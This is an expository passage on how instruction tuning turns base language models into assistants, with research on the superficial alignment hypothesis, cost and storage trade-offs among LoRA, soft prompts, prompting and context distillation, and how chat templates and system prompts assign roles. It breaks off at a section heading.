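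The comparison used AlpacaEval, in which a language model picks the better of two answers to each prompt, with a correction for length. Each model was compared with a version of the same base model that had undergone ordinary instruction tuning on the same examples, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Untuned Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of the comparisons, and the response-tuned version won 43.3%. For OLMo-7B-Feb2024, an early model from the Allen Institute, the figures were 4.7% and 43.7%.

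One possible explanation is that many responses begin by restating the question, so the training data would still include the instruction. Fewer than 10% of LIMA's responses do so, and OLMo's win rate was still 43.3% after the team removed most of those restatements. Another possible explanation is that the labels "user" and "assistant" in the training format suggest a conversation. Llama's win rate was 41.8% with "A" and "B" in their place.

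Hewitt and colleagues' own explanation is that a base model already knows which answers belong to which requests. To test it, they drew two unrelated instruction–response pairs at a time, $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$, and checked whether the model gave the right response a higher probability than the response to the other instruction:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

Instruction tuning did not improve how well Llama-2-7B or OLMo matched answers to requests. Guessing would succeed half the time. Llama-2-7B succeeded in 80.4% of cases before any tuning and 77.4% after instruction tuning, while OLMo succeeded in 74.5% before and 74.3% after.

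A model can pass this test and still never answer an instruction. Suppose a base model reads "Give me a recipe for lentil soup." It gives a probability of $10^{-6}$ to a second request, $10^{-40}$ to a particular soup recipe and $10^{-60}$ to a well-written answer about tax. It ranks the recipe above the tax advice but will write neither. Suppose training on many kinds of responses, without their instructions, makes both answers $10^{36}$ times more probable. The recipe rises to $10^{-4}$ and overtakes the second request, while the tax advice is still very unlikely at $10^{-24}$. Real training wouldn't raise every response's probability by the same factor, but a model could learn to follow instructions in this way without seeing any during that training.

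However, the test is easy because the wrong response is usually about a different subject, so a model can reject it by topic alone. Success therefore does not show that the model can tell a good recipe from a bad one.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, set a similar but harder task. They generated short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves things between containers. For example, a key might go into a basket and then into a box, while a photo goes from the basket into a bag. In the implicit version, they compared the model's probabilities for two continuations, one where the character takes the key from the right place and one where she takes it from a wrong place. In the explicit version, they asked the model to name the location in one word.

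In a comparison of base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2, tuning raised explicit accuracy by up to 52.4 percentage points but did not improve implicit accuracy. In the smallest model, with 1 billion weights, implicit accuracy fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The base models could evidently already follow the stories, and tuning taught them to report what had happened. Word association is an unlikely explanation, because accuracy changed by no more than 3 points when the objects had made-up names. OLMo 2's post-training also included preference training, so instruction tuning may not be responsible for the whole change.

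### Poems, chess and three rules

A base model that can match answers to requests might still need examples of what a good answer looks like. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by training on data that would be a poor guide to answering most questions. They made five small datasets, each with a single kind of task, and again measured win rates against the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning:

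| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems, from their titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes, from the name of the dish | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games, from the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

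When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems replied in prose. The model trained on mathematics gave ordinary answers to most questions, but tended to end them with four hash marks and a number, as its training solutions did. It followed the training format closely only when a question resembled a school mathematics problem.

Models trained on chess were the exception, and they replied to almost everything with chess games. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because nearly all games begin with one of a few moves. Training can then make a model almost certain to start with one of those moves, whatever the request, and it goes on to write the rest of the game.

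These results are a warning to companies that tune a model for one job. A model trained only to draft replies for the kettle shop may also answer medical questions, and nobody will have checked those answers. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise developers to test such models as thoroughly as they would a general chatbot.

They went on to ask how complicated the change from base model to assistant has to be. The token counts from Lin and colleagues don't settle this. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and finding the right move in the other 5% could still take great skill. So Hewitt and colleagues tried to write the change down by hand. Their rules give every token $w$ in the vocabulary a score, from which they compute a probability $p_{\text{rules}}$. They multiply this by the base model's probability and rescale, so that the results add up to 1:

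$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The first rule makes the marker that ends a response steadily more probable as the response gets longer. The second raises or lowers the probability of fifteen tokens by a fixed amount throughout the response. The tokens it makes less probable include "I", "We" and "should", which the base model often used to begin a mistaken refusal, and the angle bracket, which it used when it began to repeat the formatting. The third rule makes any token that has already appeared in the response less probable.

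None of the rules depends on what the user asked. Yet with them, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of its comparisons without instruction tuning, about as many as after the best single-task training. Removing the rule on ending lowered the win rate to 10.4%, removing the rule on repetition lowered it to 14.3%, and removing the rule on the fifteen tokens lowered it to 16.3%.

These win rates are against an assistant that is weak by current standards, a model with 7 billion weights tuned on about a thousand examples. Hewitt and colleagues also adjusted the rules by hand on a separate set of prompts. They printed three of the rule-based model's answers, chosen without regard to quality, and considered only one of them really good. The experiments show that it takes very little to make a base model respond to requests, but they provide much less evidence about what it takes to make the responses correct.

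These results would be less surprising if the models had already seen instruction data in pretraining. Meta has not ruled that out for Llama 2, but OLMo's developers did not deliberately include any, and response tuning and single-task tuning both gave similar results on OLMo.

### Where more training keeps helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured correctness instead of preference. They fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on mathematics, programming, multi-step questions and instruction following, starting with 100 examples and going up to 10,000 where the data allowed. Scores kept rising, roughly in line with a power law:

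$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the score, $D$ the number of examples, and $b$ a constant for each model and task. If $b$ were 4, every doubling of the data would multiply the score by $2^{1/4}$, or about 1.19. This growth has to stop before the score reaches 100%, but it continued throughout the range they tested. The trend was less regular for instruction following than for the other tasks.

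They then compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained on 1,000 examples. The one trained on LIMA's examples solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while the one trained on mathematics problems solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the answers to those same problems using LIMA's own evaluation prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained model in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics-trained model in 0.24%. This result shows that a comparison based on style can be very misleading, although GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model on multi-step questions.

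Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the mistakes by type. Formatting errors levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size of several thousand.

One of their experiments concerned knowledge that the base model could not have had. They wrote two questions about each of 100 news events from after its training data ended. One asked about the event directly, and the other needed a further step, such as naming the father of the singer in the news. They compared the base model with a version already trained to answer multi-step questions about older facts. The table gives the percentage of further-step questions that each answered correctly:

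| | Base model | Trained on multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the news | 12 | 27 |
| After fine-tuning on the news | 37 | 55 |
| With the event in the prompt | 34 | 71 |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning helps a model learn and use new facts. Their figures support the claim about using facts better than the claim about learning them. Before either model had seen the news, the one trained in reasoning already scored 15 points higher than the base model. Fine-tuning on the news added 28 points to its score and 25 to the base model's. When the event was in the prompt, the gains were 44 and 22 points, so the training had mainly made the model better at using what it read.

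Lambert bases his objection on the field's history. In the months after ChatGPT's release, many papers reported that limited instruction tuning could approximate the results of training on human preferences. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, later work has repeatedly found that preference training and related methods are hard to do without.

Studies of a model's internal layers give each side some support. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, and the last layers produce the probabilities for the next token. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights. In the largest OLMo 2, the two versions represented text almost identically through the first 56 layers, with a similarity above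 0.98 out of 1, but the similarity fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. When the team fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight model themselves, the last layer's weights changed about twice as much as those in the early layers. One would expect large changes close to the output if tuning mainly affects wording.

But training only those last layers worked badly. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five blocks of layers and added adapters, small sets of trainable weights, to selected blocks. On GSM8K, OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5% with adapters in the second block alone and 28% with adapters throughout. The 1-billion-weight model scored 13.5% with adapters in the last block alone and 19% with adapters throughout. Improving at mathematics apparently required changes in earlier layers, where the tuned and base models had differed little.

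The best block varied with model size, and these scores come from a single mathematics test. Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between base and tuned models, which tests each block's contribution more directly. In the example they report, accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test changed by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to support a conclusion.

Rising scores alone don't refute the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have become better at reasoning or may have learned to apply the reasoning they already had more effectively, and either change could produce the same test score. They also trained on one task at a time, whereas LIMA's examples were meant to produce a general assistant. Settling the question would require defining what it means for a capability to be in the model already.

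### The shortest program that does the job

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition. They ask how much information someone has to add to a model before it performs a task well. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with access to the model:

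$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

The model's weights don't count towards a program's length. Without a model, a program that solves school math word problems would presumably have to be very long. The hypothesis is that many such tasks need only a short program once the pretrained model is available.

In practice the programs are Python scripts, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the bits in each script and the data it includes, but not the standard software libraries. Some scripts include a prompt, some include examples on which they fine-tune the model, and some include finished adapter weights. The same measure therefore applies to URIAL, LIMA and adapters. The model itself compresses the prompts and examples. A token it gives probability $p$ takes up $-\log_2 p$ bits, so text that the model predicts well takes up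 very few bits.

The programs were very short. With only a minimal template, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. Most of the best programs at this length use prompts. If this one does, its script takes up 3,704 bits and its compressed prompt only about 650. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

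Vergara-Browne and colleagues used Olmo 3 checkpoints from before midtraining, the stage at which the Allen Institute added instruction data, so that data cannot explain the results. Pretraining was still necessary. The best program they found for an Olmo 3 7B with random weights solved 1.1% of the mathematics problems, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model.

They then measured how post-training affects the length of program needed. The best scores they could get from the pretrained Olmo 3 7B required programs of about 5 million bits for mathematics and 25 million for IFEval, the test of checkable constraints. With the post-trained version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further gain. Post-training shortened the necessary program by a factor of roughly 500 for mathematics and 2,500 for IFEval. On this account, pretraining makes strong performance possible,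 and post-training allows a short prompt to produce it.

The team notes that the post-training data for these models included training material for both GSM8K and IFEval, so some of the shortening may come from practice on the tested tasks. To separate the effect of this practice from that of post-training in general, they repeated the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a set of inference problems with written explanations. They present those results only as curves, and all the numbers they give for the shortening come from the two tasks the models had trained on. The measurements also do not isolate instruction tuning, because "post-training" here covers every stage up to reinforcement learning.

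The definition directly answers the critics. Raghavendra and Lambert had taken the hypothesis to mean that performance should level off after a little training. But because the definition includes a target score, a task can require a short program to reach one score and a long one to reach the next. A 151-kilobyte program, the size of a photograph, took Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, and much larger programs barely improved on that. So a short program can be enough to reach 72% even if the score keeps rising with much more training.

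Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reply to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which objects that earlier work never measured how superficial alignment is. By their account, the paper counts knowledge as superficial only if training the output layer alone brings it out, and finds that reasoning needs more than that. When they tried the method on Olmo 3 7B, the programs it produced were neither short nor accurate. Its failure on reasoning tasks therefore doesn't rule out other short routes to a good score.

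The new definition is easier to satisfy than the old claim. It requires "many" tasks, a "relatively small" program and a "relatively high" score, but its proposers don't quantify these terms because they see no principled threshold. No procedure can compute the true shortest length, so every figure is an upper bound. They also cannot measure how long a program would have to be without the model, so the amount of information that pretraining supplies is unknown.

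One of their own results fits the critics' view at least as well. The best GSM8K score they got from the pretrained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, was 58.4%, even when they retrained all of its weights on the task. After post-training, the same model reached 82.8%. A better program might close that gap, but nobody has shown one. SmolLM3 also went through further pretraining between the two checkpoints, so post-training may not account for the whole gain.

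Program length also leaves out the work of finding the program. For the mathematics adapters, it counts only the finished weights, but a developer also has to collect the 395,000 problems they were trained on and pay for the training.

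## One set of weights for many tasks

Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not count the model's weights towards the length of a program. A company whose tasks share one set of weights can likewise leave those weights out when it calculates what each extra task requires. Each extra task needs storage, chip memory and some extra computation on every request. The amounts differ enormously between full fine-tuning, adapters, soft prompts and plain text.

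### What each method stores

Full fine-tuning for one task produces a second model of the same size. The other methods freeze the model and add something small to it.

Early adapters were small extra layers placed between the model's existing layers. Every token had to pass through them in sequence, which added time. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) timed a model with about 350 million weights on one short input. The model took 19.8 milliseconds without adapters and 23.9 or 25.8 with them, depending on the adapter design.

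Their own method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, avoids the delay. A layer of the model multiplies its input $x$ by large matrices of weights. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$h = W_0x + BAx = (W_0 + BA)\,x$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$, where $r$, called the rank, is small. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ to get a single matrix of the original size, so the model runs at its original speed.

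Each adapted matrix adds $2dr$ trained weights. In GPT-3, the matrices that LoRA adapts have 12,288 rows and columns, or 151 million weights each. With a rank of 4, $B$ and $A$ together have 98,304. Hu and colleagues adapted two matrices in each of the model's 96 layers, which makes 192 matrices in all:

$$2 \times 192 \times 12{,}288 \times 4 \approx 18.9 \text{ million}$$

That is about 0.01% of GPT-3's weights, and even fewer can be enough. With a rank of 1, GPT-3 scored 73.4% on turning questions into database queries, compared with 73.8% after full fine-tuning. On an inference test, it scored 91.3%, compared with 89.5%. Hu and colleagues don't expect such small ranks to work for every task, and they name a task in a language missing from pretraining as a likely exception.

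Later comparisons often put full fine-tuning slightly ahead of LoRA, but training settings can account for a gap that small. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained models with 400 million weights to label user prompts as safe or unsafe. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points when the models learned from the labels alone. The team then tuned the learning rate for each method on one of the models and repeated the comparison with 15 runs per method. LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%.

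A soft prompt is smaller still. A language model first turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers it looks up in a table. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a few additional vectors in front of the input and trained only those vectors, which needn't correspond to any word. The number of trained weights is the number of added vectors times the length of each, so five vectors for the largest T5 come to $5 \times 4{,}096 = 20{,}480$ weights, compared with 11 billion in a full copy of the model.

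Soft prompts are small, but they are a risky choice because their results have been uneven. With 100 vectors, they matched full fine-tuning on a set of language-understanding tests, but only in the largest T5. When Hu and colleagues tried them on GPT-3, they reached 63.1% on the database queries, more than ten points below LoRA. Hu and colleagues suspect that adding many artificial vectors makes the input too unlike the pretraining data.

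A text prompt requires no access to the weights, so it also works with models that a company can only rent.

### A hundred tasks

Suppose a company has a hundred tasks and a model as large as GPT-3, but with room for longer inputs. Its 175 billion weights take up 350 GB at 2 bytes (16 bits) each. The table is also based on an average of four characters per token.

| Method | Per task | 100 tasks | 100 tasks with the shared model |
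|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 350 GB | 35 TB | no shared model |
| Adapter with 1% of the weights | 3.5 GB | 350 GB | 700 GB |
| LoRA, as published for GPT-3 | 35 MB | 3.5 GB | 354 GB |
| Soft prompt of 100 vectors | 2.5 MB | 250 MB | 350 GB |
| Text prompt of 2,000 tokens | 8 KB | 0.8 MB | 350 GB |

Nearly all of the storage saving comes from sharing one model across tasks. A LoRA adapter is over four thousand times the size of a text prompt, but using prompts instead of adapters reduces total storage by only about 1%. Storage alone is therefore a strong reason to avoid keeping a full copy of the model for each task, but only a weak reason to choose prompts over small adapters.

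Disk space is also fairly cheap compared with memory on the chips that run the model, and the weights have to be in that memory before the model can answer. With a full copy for each task, the company either keeps 35 TB of weights loaded or moves 350 GB every time it switches tasks. If the kettle shop's complaint sorter receives ten requests an hour, giving it a full copy would leave a group of expensive chips idle most of the day.

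### Requests that can run together

To generate one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Once the chip has read a weight, it can use that weight for many requests, so providers process requests in batches. Running fifty requests in one batch costs far less than running them separately.

Requests with different text prompts can share a batch because they differ only in their input. For example, a model can process a summary for the kettle shop and a translation for a law firm together, using the same weights. Requests with different soft prompts can also share a batch. Fully fine-tuned models each have their own weights, so requests to different models can't be batched together, and a task with little traffic rarely fills a batch by itself.

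With LoRA, if the developer has added $BA$ to the model's weights, every request in a batch must belong to the same task. To change tasks, the server subtracts $BA$ and adds the next task's $BA$. The server can instead keep the adapters separate. It then computes $W_0x$ for every request and adds $B_iA_ix$, using the adapter for that request's task $i$.

An adapter adds only 98,304 multiplications to the 151 million for each adapted matrix. Organising the extra work is harder, because the right adapters must be in memory when their requests arrive, and chips are inefficient at many small, different multiplications. According to the survey *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026), mixed batches often require specialised low-level code and scheduling rules to keep delays down. A provider with thousands of customers can afford to build that, while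 a small company may prefer to send text.

### Reading the same prompt a million times

A prompt takes up almost no disk space, but the model has to process it with every request. If a company puts 2,000 tokens of instructions before each of a million daily requests, the model processes two billion extra tokens a day. At $2.50 per million input tokens, OpenAI's price for GPT-4o in January 2026, those tokens cost $5,000 a day. If the requests themselves average 100 tokens, the repeated instructions make up about 95% of the input.

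Prefix caching removes most of this repetition. As a model processes text, each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. In the usual design, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they are identical in every request that begins with the same text. A server can compute them once for the instructions, store them, and start processing each new request where the instructions end. Providers that offer this usually charge less for the cached part.

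The match has to be exact from the first token. If the shop puts the customer's name at the top of its instructions, the model must recompute everything after the name for each customer. Developers therefore put fixed text first and anything that varies last.

The cached vectors are also much larger than the text. With GPT-3's dimensions and 2 bytes per number, a single token requires

$$2 \times 96 \times 12{,}288 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 4.7 \text{ MB}$$

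for its keys and values across all layers. A 2,000-token prompt grows from 8 KB on disk to about 9.4 GB in memory, nearly three times the size of a 1% adapter. A hundred such prompts would take up 940 GB, more than the model itself. Most newer models store much less per token, and a server can discard a cached prompt that nobody is using and recompute it later. Still, the memory advantage of prompts over adapters can disappear once the server is running. Caching also doesn't make the prompt free, because every new token still has to draw on the stored vectors for all 2,000.

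### Training a prompt into the weights

Context distillation removes the prompt altogether. A developer trains a copy of the model to respond without the prompt as the original responds with it. For a prompt $c$ and requests $x$, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid c, x)\;\big\|\;p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The algorithm adjusts only $\theta'$ while the original weights $\theta$ stay fixed. Nobody has to write example answers, because the prompted model generates them. A simpler version generates answers with the prompt in place, deletes the prompt, and fine-tunes on what remains. Kutasov and colleagues used this version on Claude.

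The method produces a new set of weights or a new adapter, which the company again has to store and schedule for the task. The company also has to retrain whenever the instructions change, so a shop that edits its refund policy every month would gain little. The method suits long instructions that rarely change and accompany a large number of requests.

Preply, an online tutoring company, wanted to track which points of English grammar its learners had mastered. It first prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 3,810 tokens of definitions, rules and examples. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) describes how the company replaced GPT-5.4 with a version of Qwen3.5 with only 0.8 billion weights. The team trained a LoRA adapter on about 187,000 examples, with most of the labels coming from GPT-5.4, and the small model then needed a prompt of just 375 tokens.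 The training moved instructions from the prompt into the weights, as context distillation does, but it wasn't context distillation in the strict sense because the teacher was a different model and the team corrected its answers. The grammar analysis now costs 6.2% of what it did with GPT-5.4, excluding lesson transcription and the requests that still go to larger models when the small one fails.

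### Where task-specific training does better

Preply's small model was also more accurate. For each sentence a learner speaks, it has to identify which of 34 grammar concepts occur, copy out the exact words, and judge whether the learner used them correctly. Celikik and colleagues tested it on 689 sentences that reflected normal traffic. Two people labelled each sentence independently and a third settled their disagreements. Recall is the share of the human labels that a model reproduced, and precision is the share of its own labels that were right:

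| Model | Recall, concept only | Recall, all three parts | Precision, all three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 76.4% | 62.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 89.7% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, untrained | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, trained | 94.4% | 85.2% | 82.7% |

The trained model's recall is about 5 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's for naming the concept and 9 points higher when everything must match. Some of that lead probably comes from knowing Preply's conventions, such as where a marked phrase should begin and end. Such conventions are easier to learn from thousands of examples than from a page of rules.

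Fine-tuning alone did not produce this result. When Celikik and colleagues trained the same small model on GPT-5.4's original labels, it found only 44.5% of the full annotations, fewer than GPT-5.4 did. The improvement came after they had GPT-5.4 review the labels using grammar software, filtered out invalid ones, and generated 90,000 more examples with more rare concepts and mistakes. They trained each version only once, so small differences between models mean little, but the 40-point gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

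Public tests show a more mixed picture. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared prompted versions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three fine-tuned encoders, small models that turn a text into a label and cannot write replies. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the categories:

| Test | Training examples | Best encoder | Best prompted model |
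|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 (short opinions) | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| AG News (4 topics) | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

A language model learns from ordinary text how to tell whether a review is favourable. Training helped more with news topics, where the boundaries between categories are partly a matter of convention. Prices differed much more than accuracy did. A million requests cost $5 to $33 with the encoders and $192 to $2,702 with the prompted models. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 are old by now, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best current models would do.

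Whether a fine-tuned model beats a larger prompted one can depend on which larger model it is compared with. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) tested models on detecting anxiety in social media posts. A LoRA-tuned Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights scored 0.812, just above GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.806 and below Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.846. Both larger models used the same prompt.

*Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (2024) reports that small tuned models needed only about 100 labelled examples on average to match large prompted ones across eight tasks. Allowing for variation between runs doubled or tripled that number. Large prompted models were weaker then than they are now, so small models may well need more examples to match them today.

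All of these scores come from test data that resembles the training data. Alderete and colleagues also tested their safety classifiers on prompts from other sources, and compared them with Ministral 3 8B, a model about twenty times larger that had only a prompt. Accuracy here is the average of the scores on safe and unsafe prompts:

| Test | Trained 400M models | Prompted 8B model |
|---|---|---|
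| Same source as the training data, accuracy | 78.0–84.6% | 76.8–78.9% |
| Real chat traffic, accuracy | 75.4–86.3% | 78.3–84.0% |
| Synthetic adversarial prompts, accuracy | 54.5–69.6% | 73.2–77.9% |
| Harmless prompts that look harmful, wrongly flagged | 27.1–66.0% | 2.0–2.6% |

The trained models had apparently learned what unsafe prompts look like in one collection, and a harmless question about killing a computer process can look much like them. Duplicates in the training data had also raised the share of unsafe prompts to 59%, which may have made the models quicker to flag prompts. Training one model to write a short reason after each verdict cut its false alarm rate from 66% to 29%, still more than ten times the larger model's rate. If a company's inputs keep changing, a trained classifier will therefore probably perform worse in use than it did on the test.

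Automated search can also improve prompts, which makes them stronger competitors than hand-written ones. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) run a system on a few examples and give a language model the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. The model proposes a new prompt, and the search keeps it if the score on those examples rises. The search then builds on prompts that do best on at least one example, not just the one with the highest average, so that it doesn't get stuck on a single approach.

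They compared the prompt search with reinforcement learning on the same model, Qwen3 8B, using LoRA. The average score over six tasks was 45.2 with the starting prompts, 48.9 after reinforcement learning and 54.9 with the optimised prompts. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 attempts per task, while the prompt search used about 3,900 on average. Reinforcement learning did better only on competition mathematics, with 38% against 32%. It reduces each attempt to a number, whereas the prompt search can use an explanation of what went wrong. The experiment doesn't show how optimised prompts would compare with supervised training on a large, carefully checked dataset like Preply's.

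### Keeping a task when the model changes

An adapter works only with the weights it was trained with, but a prompt can be reused with another model. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts for Qwen3 8B, then used them unchanged with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. These prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts optimised on that model itself.

This matters to companies that rent models, because providers retire them. OpenAI is also ending self-service fine-tuning. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used it cannot start, and existing customers cannot create new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will work only until OpenAI retires the base model, which for tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is 14 January 2027. Customers can try an existing prompt on the recommended replacement, but those with a tuned model have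 to find another way to train. Preply avoided this dependence by training a model whose weights it can download and run on rented machines.

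## How a system prompt gives a model its role

Companies can reuse a prompt with another model, but each model receives the text in its own format. Suppose the kettle shop runs an assistant on its website. The developer writes in the system prompt that the assistant works for the shop, replies politely in a few sentences, and offers refunds only within 30 days of delivery. A customer then types that her kettle leaks and asks for a refund.

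### From separate messages to one sequence

The shop's program sends the model's provider a list of messages, each with a message role, a label for where the text came from. The shop's rules have the role "system" and the customer's complaint has the role "user". *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a survey of prompts found in software code, reports that 64% of the prompts consisted of exactly two messages, and 96% of those pairs were a system message followed by a user message. Developers apparently write the system message once and put each new input in the user message.

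A language model takes a single sequence of tokens, so software has to join the messages using the model's chat template, a fixed format that marks where each message begins and whose it is. The marks are special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure and no linguistic content. In *Supernova* (2025), the report on a model of that name, token 8 marks a system message, 9 a user message, 10 the assistant's reply, 11 a call to an outside tool and 12 the tool's response.

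Let $s$ stand for the tokens of the shop's rules and $u$ for those of the complaint. With these markers, the model would first receive $(8, s, 9, u)$. If it has access to the shop's order records, it may continue with token 11 and a request $c$ for the delivery date. The shop's program looks up the order and appends the result $r$, and the sequence becomes

$$(8,\; s,\; 9,\; u,\; 11,\; c,\; 12,\; r,\; 10)$$

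The final 10 marks the start of the assistant's reply, which the model then generates. If $r$ gives a delivery date twelve days ago, the refund rule in $s$ makes the model likely to offer a refund. The customer sees only the reply. When she writes again, the program sends the whole sequence with her new message at the end, so every request begins with the shop's rules.

The tokens that mark a role differ between model families, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes, because each model learned the template its developer trained it on. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model whose template adds a separate developer message. Google's Gemma 2 has no system role, so *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) used a system prompt only for the other two models it tested.

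Some chat templates add text that the developer never wrote. Dream 7B's template puts "You are a helpful assistant." before a user message sent without a system prompt, according to *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Researchers who compare a system prompt with "no system prompt" may therefore be comparing it with a hidden default prompt.

### How the first message becomes standing rules

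The marker for a system message has no authority of its own. Before training, token 8 is as meaningless to the network as any other number, and the model learns its effect from conversations in the template. Take a training conversation with system message $s$, user messages $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and replies $y_1, y_2, \dots$ Training lowers

$$-\sum_{k} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid s, u_1, y_1, \dots, u_k)$$

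As in other instruction tuning, only the replies count towards this loss, but the context for every reply includes the system prompt $s$. Suppose $s$ limits answers to one sentence, and every reply in the example follows this rule, even when the user asks something complicated. Using $s$ then helps the model predict every reply, not only the first. After training on many conversations with different rules, the model has learned that text after the system marker applies to all the replies that follow.

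Developers choose which behaviour this training links to the system message. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the training program puts the same safety policy in the system message before each request. One of the evaluations leaves the policy out, which shows how much of the behaviour depends on it.

A model learns the assistant's role from its training data, and it can learn the user's role the same way. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes system prompts that tell the model it is a user talking to an assistant and what that user wants. Researchers used an ordinary template and trained the model on the user's side of real conversations. It learned to write the user's messages and to produce a special token that ends the conversation. A model trained this way can still confuse who is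 speaking, since the roles are only patterns it has learned.

### From invented conversations to system messages

Developers gave models a role through text in the prompt before system messages existed. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, cast Anthropic's base models as an assistant by putting 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, before each request. The natural continuation was another conversation with the same helpful assistant. The label "Human:" marked the user's turns, and the software stopped the model when it generated this label.

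Two of the researchers had written the prompt's conversations without much planning. The assistant never refused a dangerous request in them, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. The prompt lowered the scores of small models on unrelated tests and left those of large models roughly unchanged. Its 4,600 words also took up about 6,000 of the 8,192 tokens in the models' context window. Askell and colleagues freed that space by training the prompt into the weights through context distillation.

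They also suspected that prompting had limits. A prompted model imitates the assistants in its training text, so it might imply that it can book a flight when it can't.

Instruction tuning made the invented conversations unnecessary, because a tuned model already answers as an assistant and needs only a sentence or two to adjust how it does so. In 2023 that text got its own place in the input when OpenAI published ChatML, a chat format that marks messages with two special tokens. Other developers adapted it. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that uses a single token already present in the model's pretraining data. PLaMo 2's developers also considered putting task instructions in the system role, but chose the user role because that matched their pretraining data. The division between standing rules and requests is a convention that varies between developers.

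### What companies write in them

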